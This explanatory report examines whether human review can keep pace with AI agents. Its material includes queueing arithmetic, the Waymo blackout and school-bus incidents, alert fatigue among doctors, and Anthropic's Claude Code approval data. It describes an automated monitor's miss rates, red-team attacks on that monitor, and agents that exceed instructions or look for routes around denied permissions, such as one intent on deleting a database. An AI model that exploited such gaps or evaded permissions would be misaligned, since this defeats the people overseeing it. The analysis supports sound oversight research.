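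The figures for reading time are stronger evidence of a limit. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the weekly figures as 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer who spent a 40-hour week only reading could get through about 9% of the output, without checking any of it. Much of that text probably doesn't need to be read, since it includes intermediate steps as well as results. But engineers in that department could not follow a rule that a person must read everything before approving it, so they have to rely on summaries, samples, automatic tests or other agents.

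The agents also made poor use of people's attention. One engineer said they reported trivial problems with as much urgency as serious ones. Sorting requests by urgency takes little effort and greatly shortens the wait for urgent ones. In the refund queue with 27 claims an hour, suppose that three are urgent and the clerk takes those first after finishing each review. The mean time to a decision falls from 20 minutes to about 4 for urgent claims and rises to about 22 for the others. This benefit disappears if every agent marks its request as urgent.

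Employees responded by building tools to manage their agents. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work", which includes planning agents' work, reviewing their output, monitoring them on dashboards and writing instructions for them. Some employees set up one agent to sort the other agents' requests. The share of interactive sessions devoted to meta-work rose from 10% to 22%, according to an automatic classifier applied to one-line summaries of 2,000 chats. In an April survey, a fifth of the answers to an open question about daily work described a shift from doing the work to "managing Claudes".

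Meta-work can shorten attention time, and so raise fan-out, but it also uses attention. An employee who spends a day building a filter that saves ten minutes a day needs about ten working weeks to recover that time. It is hard to tell from the study whether the effort at Anthropic was worthwhile, because adoption of the tools was not random and the company tripled in size within a year.

Wilmers and colleagues found that code written by agents was no more likely to need deleting or reversing than code the same people wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. This is reassuring about the agents, but the comparison would not reveal a drop in reviewers' scrutiny if it was equal for both kinds of code.

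### Waiting for a code review

Software teams were waiting for approval long before they had AI agents. At many companies, code review requires a second developer to approve a change before it can join the shared code. In *Modern Code Review*, Sadowski and colleagues (2018) examined nine million reviewed changes at Google and found that the median time from request to approval was under four hours. They cite earlier research that found medians of roughly 15 to 20 hours for projects at AMD and Microsoft and for Google's Chrome OS.

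The median developer at Google spent only 2.6 hours a week on reviews, less than 7% of a 40-hour week. At that load, the queueing formula predicts that a change should wait hardly longer than the review itself takes. Changes waited longer because reviewers had other work and came to the request when that work allowed. As with the drones, much of the delay probably arose before anyone looked at the problem.

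These figures describe people reviewing code written by other people, years before agents wrote much of it, so they give a baseline but show little about the present. If the number of changes per developer rose fivefold, as it did at Anthropic, and each still took a colleague as long to review, 2.6 hours of review a week would become 13, about a third of the working week. Reviewers could still manage that, but they could no longer fit it around their other work.

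### When the gate is full

In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) writes the condition for reviewers to keep up with incoming items as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of items that need review, *L* is the time each requires and *C* is the reviewers' total time. An organisation that does not meet this condition can let the queue grow, spend less time on each item or admit fewer items.

Suppose the refund clerk, who can handle 30 claims an hour, starts receiving 36 an hour. If the clerk reviews each claim just as carefully, the backlog grows by six claims an hour. After an eight-hour day, 48 claims are waiting, and the last customer in line will wait more than an hour and a half of the clerk's working time. At the same rate, the backlog reaches 96 by the end of the next day.

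The clerk could instead keep up with 36 claims an hour by cutting the average review from 120 seconds to 100 or less. This is harder to detect than a backlog, because nobody has to announce it and the queue doesn't grow. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then search less, grant more patents, and grant patents that are less likely to be valid.

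Hiring more clerks raises *C*, but the load may soon outgrow it again. Naito shows that if the load grows by a fixed percentage every year while review capacity otherwise stays the same, a one-time doubling of capacity only postpones the overflow, by 2.6 years if growth is 30% a year. Halving a moderate growth rate does much more, because it roughly doubles the time before the overflow. This is a mathematical argument with assumed growth rates, and it fails if capacity can grow by as large a percentage as the load, for example because reviewers get steadily better tools. A more accurate AI doesn't shorten the queue if every item still needs approval, and people may use it to produce more.

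The remaining option is to take in less work. A company that runs its own agents can do this easily because it decides how many to start and what they must ask about. An institution that accepts work from the public has less control. arXiv, where researchers post papers, usually before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month from October 1, 2026. Its notice, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), described the cap as a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and the volunteers who screen them were seeing more thin papers on narrow subjects.

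Submissions still rose. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported 42,152 for October, a record at the time. That was 4.4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, and the number of papers per day rose by only about 1%. Doubling in two years works out at about 3% a month, so growth may have slowed a little, although one month is too short to tell.

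In Naito's model, a limit on submissions stops the growth in volume from the day it takes effect, but only if it restrains the total. arXiv's cap restrains only people who would have posted more than two papers in a month, so volume can still grow if more people each post one. A cap on the total would keep the moderators' load steady, but arXiv would then have to choose which papers to turn away or make authors wait to submit.

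## What happens when many AI systems ask for help at once?

The formula for the refund clerk's queue assumes that claims arrive independently. Requests for help from AI systems that run the same software in the same city may not arrive independently, because one event can make all the systems uncertain at once. This happened in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a power cut led Waymo's driverless taxis to request human help faster than people could give it.

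### How a robotaxi asks for help

Waymo's cars use a form of deferral. The car drives itself and, when unsure, sends a question to a remote assistance agent, a person in an operations centre. The questions range from whether the cabin is clean to which path to take around an obstacle. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), agents answer requests but do not watch the cars continuously or drive them. The car can use or reject their advice.

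As of February 17, 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars. The agents worked in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. The ratio is only a rough measure of their workload, since some cars are parked and agents may answer only the types of request they are certified to handle.

Waymo put the median one-way connection delay at about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. This is only the signal's travel time, a small part of the wait. Waymo wrote in a letter to Senator Edward Markey that a car gets its answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, including the agent's review, and that cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before anyone replies (Markey's office published the letter in one file with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*,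 2026). These two statements do not cover days when every agent is busy.

### The blackout, step by step

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, Fortune reported, and traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car would sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution in its early days, and it had worked in smaller outages.

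A car that asked for confirmation waited until an agent answered, so for this one question deferral worked like an approval gate. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that the first traffic signals failed around noon and that its cars handled them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual volume. Answers slowed, and some cars stopped at dark junctions, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

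Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having problems. He called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. Waymo's Sam Cooper later said the company had wanted passengers to reach their destinations, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site. Both have a point, but suspending service did not clear the streets at once, because the cars still had to drive through the same traffic to park or return to a depot. Reports to the city about stuck cars peaked between 6 and 8 pm.

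Stationary cars also blocked one another. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith points out that agents may then have to free particular cars first, because answering the oldest request achieves nothing if the car in front is still waiting. Smith also speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than a shortage of agents alone would.

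The fullest account of the effect on emergency services is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed on behalf of itself and the city's fire, police and emergency departments. A stopped Waymo held up an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 pm. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another car completely blocked a street near an active fire, stopping a second unit after the first crew had arrived. A dispatcher who called Waymo at 5:43 was still on hold at 5:53. Stopped Waymos also blocked seven public transport vehicles, one of them for 41 minutes.

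Dispatchers also had to queue for help. Between about 3 and 8 pm, they called the hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the roads.

The backlog of requests does not explain every incident. A Waymo was in the way of firefighters at the burning substation at about 2:20 pm, well before the surge that Waymo describes. The SFMTA also acknowledges it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. It counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes the true number was higher because staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

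### How many cars stopped?

Waymo reported 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in its filing. Only 829 Waymo vehicles drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, an average of just under two stops per vehicle. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, misread the filing in its summary of a March 2, 2026 hearing, where a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors questioned Waymo. SFCTA wrote that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis had stalled, but no more than 829 can have stalled there.

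Some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals, because the count also includes cars caught in ordinary congestion. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. People had to fetch the car in the remaining cases, at least 63 according to the SFCTA. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, the cars would have averaged fewer than one stop for every four crossings, so they got through most dark junctions without a long wait.

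However, the count is a poor measure of how badly the cars obstructed traffic, because a two-minute stop counts the same as an hour-long one. Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted.

### Why staffing for the average fails

A ratio of agents to cars that works well on ordinary days can fail completely when the cars share a problem. Imagine a fleet of 1,000 cars with 25 agents, or 40 cars per agent. Each car sends one request for help an hour on average, and each request takes an agent about a minute to answer. That keeps about 17 of the 25 agents busy. If the requests arrive independently and at random, only about 4% have to wait, and the average wait across all requests is less than a second.

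Now suppose a blackout cuts power to the traffic signals where 300 of the cars are driving, and all 300 request confirmation within the same minute. Even if the agents ignore the other 700 cars, the last of the 300 waits about 12 minutes for an answer.

The car then drives on and meets another dark signal. If this happens after every five minutes of driving, the fan-out formula gives six cars per agent (5/1 + 1), compared with 61 on an ordinary day. The 25 agents can handle 150 cars, but there are 300, so the queue never clears. At any moment, about 125 cars are driving, 25 are getting an answer and 150 are waiting. Each car stands still for seven minutes out of every twelve.

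| | Ordinary day | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Cars that need the agents | 1,000 | 300 |
| Time between one answer and the next question | 60 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Cars one agent can keep moving, at most | 61 | 6 |
| Average wait before an agent starts on a request | Under a second | 6 minutes |

A bigger company with the same ratio of cars to agents would do no better in the blackout. On ordinary days, a large pool of agents gains from sharing one queue, as the two refund clerks did, but it loses this advantage when all the cars need help at once. With 600 cars and 50 agents, each car would still be stopped for seven minutes out of twelve.

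To keep all 300 cars moving, the company would need at least 50 agents for them and another 12 for the rest of the fleet, two and a half times its normal staff. Most of these agents would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Having the cars ask for help less often would be much cheaper. If they crossed nine out of ten dark signals without asking, six agents could look after all 300.

The published figures do not fully explain the real blackout. If each of the 7,000 crossings had taken an agent a full minute, and the requests had come evenly between noon and 11 pm, about 11 agents could have handled them. That is far fewer than 70, although Waymo has not published how many were on duty that night. Perhaps the requests came in a short burst, took much longer than a minute or needed agents with a particular certificate. Cars stuck in the resulting traffic may also have sent more requests.

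A shared cause can also disable the help itself. Gioino (2026) reported that over a hundred Baidu robotaxis froze at once in Wuhan, China, on March 31, 2026, trapping some passengers for up to two hours. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). According to Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026), robotaxi companies run routing, navigation and remote assistance on shared central systems, so a fault there can stop many cars together. One passenger in Wuhan needed 30 minutes to reach customer service. In other cases, even immediate advice would not help. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, describes holiday gridlock that drained the batteries of idling Waymos, which then blocked traffic for hours.

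### What Waymo changed and what it kept secret

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests its cars send to staff. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context at dark signals. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo's product director, Chinmay Jain, told the hearing that the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". An automatic alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can act sooner than they did in December. Waymo told the supervisors that it had also introduced a system for ranking operational problems by priority and given its hotline staff more training.

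The regional setting addresses the mechanism directly by removing a human check, so it is an improvement only if the cars judge dark junctions well by themselves. It also works only for a cause that Waymo has anticipated. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reported that the company recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 because of problems with closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections. Police also had to direct traffic by hand during the December blackout, so a car that no longer asks about dark signals could still get stuck at the same junctions.

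Zoox, another robotaxi company, said in its own letter to Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, calls in more of them or reduces the number of robotaxis available. It can do this without knowing why the cars need help, but cars already on the road would still need somewhere to go.

At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic, its ratio of remote staff to vehicles, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January Waymo had also refused to give the regulator the number of stalled vehicles, citing trade secrets, but it published the count of stops three weeks later. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood said that city staff had spent 50 minutes on hold when the law requires a response within 30 seconds, and he urged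 Waymo to have many more staff available in emergencies. The city cannot work out how many would be enough without knowing how long the cars were stopped and how many staff were working that evening.

### Seven companies and a school bus

This secrecy is common in the industry. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven American developers of self-driving vehicles about their remote assistance for his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), and all seven refused to disclose how often their vehicles need it. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests means little, because cars resolve most of them alone, and that competitors could learn from the number. The companies were more open about connection delays.

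| Company | One-way connection delay | Can a remote worker drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not disclosed | No |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 milliseconds; 500 at worst | No |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds to the worker, 80 back | No |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | No |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 abroad | No, but staff can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph |
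| Zoox | 333 milliseconds at worst | No |

Markey's office criticises Waymo for the longer delay to its overseas staff and for not requiring them to hold an American driving licence. Delays of this size matter if someone is steering remotely, but much less when staff are answering a query from a stationary car. The cars in San Francisco were waiting for a free agent, so a tenth of a second made no difference to them. Markey asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate and said he was preparing legislation (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

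The companies also assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office doubts this because of an incident in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents for the federal government, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, which is illegal in Texas. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. There was no crash.

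The car was right to stop, and the agent's answer wrongly reversed that decision. In the terms used for the refund clerk, this was a false overturn. The agent was in the United States, so overseas staffing does not explain the mistake. The NTSB's preliminary report also does not suggest that the agent was overloaded or in a hurry.

The incident shows the limits of the assurance that a car can reject bad advice. A car can refuse a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. But if it asks an agent whether a bus has its signals on because it cannot tell, it has little basis for rejecting the answer. In this case the agent effectively made the decision, even though it was formally the car's.

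We can't tell from one wrong answer how often agents make mistakes, and Waymo's cars had also passed school buses before this. The company had announced a recall in December 2025 to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. The NTSB is still investigating the incidents in Austin. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months.

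## Does human scrutiny hold up as approvals multiply?

The Waymo agent who wrongly answered "No" about the school bus had neither a backlog nor a deadline, as far as investigators have reported. A reviewer with enough time for each case can therefore still miss a mistake. The queueing arithmetic is based on the minutes available for each review, but the catch rate also depends on how the reviewer uses them. A clerk who has just approved two hundred refunds may read the next one less carefully than the first.

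### Why reviewers miss things

Attention can fail in several ways, which are easy to confuse because they all lead a reviewer to approve a bad request. One is loss of vigilance, in which people watching for occasional problems tend to miss more of them as time passes, even if the work is light.

Dangerous requests are rare, which makes them harder to spot even for a reviewer who has just come on shift. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million actions by its customers' agents and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. A reviewer who had to approve every action would see about 124 reversible ones for each irreversible one, and most of the irreversible ones would probably be safe too. The reviewer would come to expect safe requests and get little practice in spotting dangerous ones.

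Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A clerk with this bias might look at a photograph of an intact kettle and still approve the refund because the AI has written "damage confirmed", and this can happen with the first claim of the day. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite experienced programmers who treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do and assume code is correct if it passes its tests. The bias is not universal, since the radiologists who saw an AI's predictions gave them too little weight.

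Approval fatigue is the decline in attention from approving many similar requests. It overlaps with loss of vigilance, but repetition causes it, so a clerk could develop it after twenty minutes of identical claims and recover when the work becomes more varied. The distinctions matter because a break may restore a tired clerk but won't help one who trusts the AI too much.

### What doctors do with medication alerts

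Hospitals have been measuring a similar problem since at least 2000. When a doctor orders a drug, prescribing software may warn, for example, that the dose is too high for the patient's kidneys or that the drug interacts badly with another. The doctor can change the order or override the warning. As at an approval gate, one click lets the work continue, and people make that click repeatedly. The roles are reversed, though, because the doctor proposes the action and the software checks it, so a doctor who ignores a warning is hardly showing automation bias.

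In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Experts who checked the overrides afterwards judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate. Part of this range comes from differences between types of alert. Doctors were usually right to override allergy warnings (63.4% to 100%), but in one study only 27% of overrides of kidney warnings were appropriate. All five studies that looked at harm to patients found more of it after inappropriate overrides.

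In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for why doctors override so many alerts, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders about recommended care and about 1,000 drug alerts a year. If overload is the cause, clinicians should accept a smaller share of alerts when more arrive at once. If repetition is the cause, they should accept a new alert most often when it first appears and less often as it becomes familiar.

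The evidence favoured overload. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. The comparison is between clinicians, so those who received more reminders may have differed in other ways. Responses to an alert do sometimes decline over time, though. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to an alert asking them to recruit patients for a trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

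If overload is the larger problem, removing redundant requests should help more than changing how they look. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* describes a group of primary care practices that had filtered out many unimportant warnings about drug interactions. The filtering may have worked, since doctors there accepted 40% of the remaining warnings. Still, in a sample of 496 overrides, drawn only from the 62 clinicians who overrode warnings most often, 158 were inappropriate.

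Labelling a drug-interaction warning "very severe" does not seem to be enough to make prescribers follow it. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 warnings with that label. One combination of blood thinners accounted for half of the warnings. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases, so most of the overridden warnings were apparently safe to ignore.

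The override rate alone therefore cannot show whether doctors are paying attention. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) examined 382 alerts from the emergency department of a hospital in Seoul. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse checked each alert and the doctor's response against the patient's records. They could not judge the response in six cases, so the table shows the other 376.

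| | Doctor overrode the alert | Doctor followed the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Alert was valid | 15 | 13 |
| Alert was not valid | 340 | 8 |

The doctors overrode 92.9% of the alerts and responded correctly to 92.4%, but they followed only 13 of the 28 valid alerts (46%). Because so few of the alerts were valid, a doctor who overrode all 382 without reading them would have been right about 93% of the time, slightly more often than the real doctors were.

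Park and colleagues chose alerts that doctors often override, so these percentages do not describe medication alerts in general. The three experts also often disagreed before they discussed a case. Even so, when valid alerts are rare, a person who overrides every alert without reading it can score as well overall as a person who reads them all and makes a few mistakes.

### Reading a 97% approval rate

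Software agents have put many people in the same position as those doctors. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running programs, used to ask users by default to approve commands before it ran them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users click by reflex.

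Reviewers may well scrutinise requests less as approvals multiply, but a high approval rate does not prove it. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99%. A second reviewer refuses all the dangerous requests and, out of caution, 200 safe ones. A third refuses 300 requests at random, which stops about three of the dangerous ones. Both of these reviewers approve 97%. To tell them apart, somebody has to know which requests were dangerous, either by planting some or by tracing later damage back to an approved request.

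The 97% also leaves out the requests that users have switched off. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point told Claude Code to skip permission checks or to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. These figures are better evidence than the 97% that users tire of approvals, since these users had decided that the requests weren't worth the interruption. But they don't show how carefully these users read the requests they did get.

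Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans. A plan involves questions that only the user can answer, such as whether a new feature belongs in this release, so a user may reject a safe plan because it is not what they wanted. Users could therefore be equally careful with plans and commands, if 39% of plans need changing and only 3% of commands do. The plan rejection rate does at least show that people will keep refusing an agent's proposals when they have their own view of them.

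### One dangerous command per session

To measure scrutiny directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. At some point in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the request.

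Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate AI model checks an agent's riskier actions and blocks those that look destructive or beyond the user's request. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the automated check stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also published how often one caught what the other missed, and the remaining figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

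| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If each command had needed approval from both the software and a person, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the automated check would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point. A second opinion helps when people and AI make different mistakes, but the testers refused only 5% of the commands that the software let through, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. Perhaps the commands that the software missed also looked more innocent to people.

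Testers caught about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Loss of vigilance or approval fatigue would produce such a decline. However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people, and those with long sessions may have been less careful from the start. Fatigue also cannot mainly explain the poor overall result, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even when they were fresh.

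Something about the request or the testers' situation must account for most of the failure. A developer whose own company's database is at stake has more reason to read a command than someone on a paid test, but the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The catch rate for working developers may well differ from 13.6%, but it would have to be several times higher to match the software's.

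More seriously, the comparison doesn't report how often the automated check wrongly blocked safe commands, so software that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The nearest figure comes from an earlier Anthropic test on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, where the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If that rate also applied to the version in the August comparison, the rate at which it caught unsafe commands would be about 220 times the rate at which it wrongly blocked safe ones. It would then improve accuracy unless more than about 99.5% of actions were already safe. A wrong block also causes little disruption, because the agent usually finds another way to do the job, and the user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

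In the same earlier test, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of these misses, the software detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Some of the 52 actions were in the test because an employee had refused them, so people evidently do catch such actions in their own work.

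Anthropic concedes that the automated check is "arguably a regression" for a user who reviews every action carefully, and in August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic sells the product and benefits if agents run for longer without stopping. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the check with synthetic examples. The check missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards.

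Evidence from real use agrees with the experiment but is harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if auto mode led to many more flags for trivial reasons, its percentage would be lower even if harm had not decreased.

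### When it makes sense not to read

A reviewer who approves without reading may be making a reasonable choice. In the model of Athey, Bryan and Gans, a person with the final say finds their own best option with probability *e*, which depends on their effort. Otherwise they take the AI's option, which is available with probability *E* and worth β to them. After the cost of the effort, their expected payoff is

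*e* + (1 − *e*)β*E* − *e*²/2.

For each small unit of extra effort, a person gains 1 − β*E* and loses *e*, so the best choice is *e* = 1 − β*E*. The gain is reduced by β*E* because success replaces something the AI would have supplied anyway. If β is 0.5 and the AI improves from *E* = 0.8 to 0.95, effort falls from 0.6 to 0.525. If β is 0.9, the same improvement cuts effort almost in half, from 0.28 to 0.145. In this model, people therefore put in the least effort when the AI is reliable and tends to choose what they would have chosen.

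The same reasoning applies to permission requests. Suppose a dangerous command does $500 of damage, and a developer catches 10% of such commands at a glance and 80% by reading carefully, which costs 50 cents of their time per request. Careful reading then prevents an extra $350 of damage per dangerous command on average, so it is worthwhile only if more than one request in 700 is dangerous.

If an agent on one side of that line makes one dangerous request in 600, the developer reads carefully, and the damage that gets through averages 17 cents per request. If a safer agent on the other side makes one in 800, the developer glances, and the average damage rises to 56 cents. An employer who pays for both the damage and the developer's time is still better off with the safer agent, because the total cost per request falls from 67 cents to 56. A customer who bears the damage and gains nothing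 from the saved time is worse off with the safer agent.

This is another possible explanation for the decline in Anthropic's experiment. A tester who has seen fifty harmless requests has some reason to think dangerous ones are rare, and so may read less carefully even when not tired. Rest would not change that expectation, but fewer and more informative requests might, which fits what Ancker and colleagues found among clinicians.

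### Approving less and interrupting more

People can supervise an agent by interrupting it as well as by approving each action. Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's instruction and the point where the agent stops, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

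Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action (human in the loop) to monitoring the AI and stepping in when needed (human on the loop). Their more frequent interruptions suggest that they are still watching. If so, users can switch off approvals without giving up oversight, and a rule requiring approval of every action would slow people down without necessarily making anything safer.

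The technology news site The Decoder was less impressed, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit, since the rate nearly doubled but rose by only four percentage points. The increase also has other possible explanations, some of which Anthropic lists. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and the default settings at the time pushed new users towards approvals. People who did not get on with the agent may also have stopped using it before they became experienced.

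Users' reasons for interrupting suggest that many interruptions are ordinary steering. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Interrupting a slow agent shows that the user is looking at the screen, but it isn't evidence that they stopped a dangerous action in time.

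Like the approval rate, the interruption rate doesn't measure how many bad actions went through. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to argue that intervention is meaningful only if users know what the system can do, can see what it is doing, and have enough control to act before a small divergence becomes a serious failure. A count of interruptions measures none of these conditions. To compare watching with approving, researchers would have to plant dangerous actions in sessions without approvals and count how many the user stops before they take effect.

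The agent can share some of the work of oversight by asking for help. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its stops increased faster with complexity than people's interruptions did. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Users may give clarifying questions more attention than permission requests because they have something to contribute. Anthropic warns that the agent may still ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

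### Redesign the gate or use it less?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi agree that current approvals work badly, but they still want a person to oversee the agent. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because users have to pursue their own goals while checking a rapid stream of plans, commands and results, and they get less practice at stepping in as the agent performs better. Part of this decline is a loss of skill over months and years, as distinct from lapses in a single session.

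Mitchell and colleagues would give the overseer's needs as much weight as the agent's abilities. For example, a reviewer could record an opinion before seeing the agent's recommendation, so as not to be influenced by it. The agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, because they are easier to judge that way than as a string of isolated commands. Employers would rotate reviewers between tasks, enforce breaks, and stop rewarding people for the volume they approve. Several of these measures take extra time, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users tend to dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

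They also describe how tired reviewers could make the agents worse. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. The next version then gets approvals even more easily. This mechanism is plausible, but they do not measure it.

One objection to Mitchell and colleagues' position is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. The researchers reply that a search engine gives its user a page to evaluate, while an agent asks permission to act in the middle of a plan. That makes the agent's request harder to judge, but it doesn't show that people cannot learn. Much of the researchers' evidence for declining abilities comes from people writing essays, using chatbots or describing their own experience, and little of it measures how well people approve agents' actions.

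Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar diagnosis. "Human-in-the-loop isn't necessarily the gold standard", he told The Register in an interview reported by The Next Web. He compared reviewers to nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but begin to ignore some after weeks of false ones. He said people repeatedly asked to approve an agent's actions will do a good job at first, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

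Brandwine would rely more on limits that do not depend on anyone's attention. Amazon prohibits some destructive actions outright, caps what each agent may access, narrows its permissions further for each task, and keeps a named person responsible for what the agent does. Brandwine argues from experience and analogy and gives no measurements in the interview. His examples also show that limits can fail. An agent fixated on deleting a database will look for another route if told only that it lacks permission, and Amazon has had better results when it also explains why the action would do harm.

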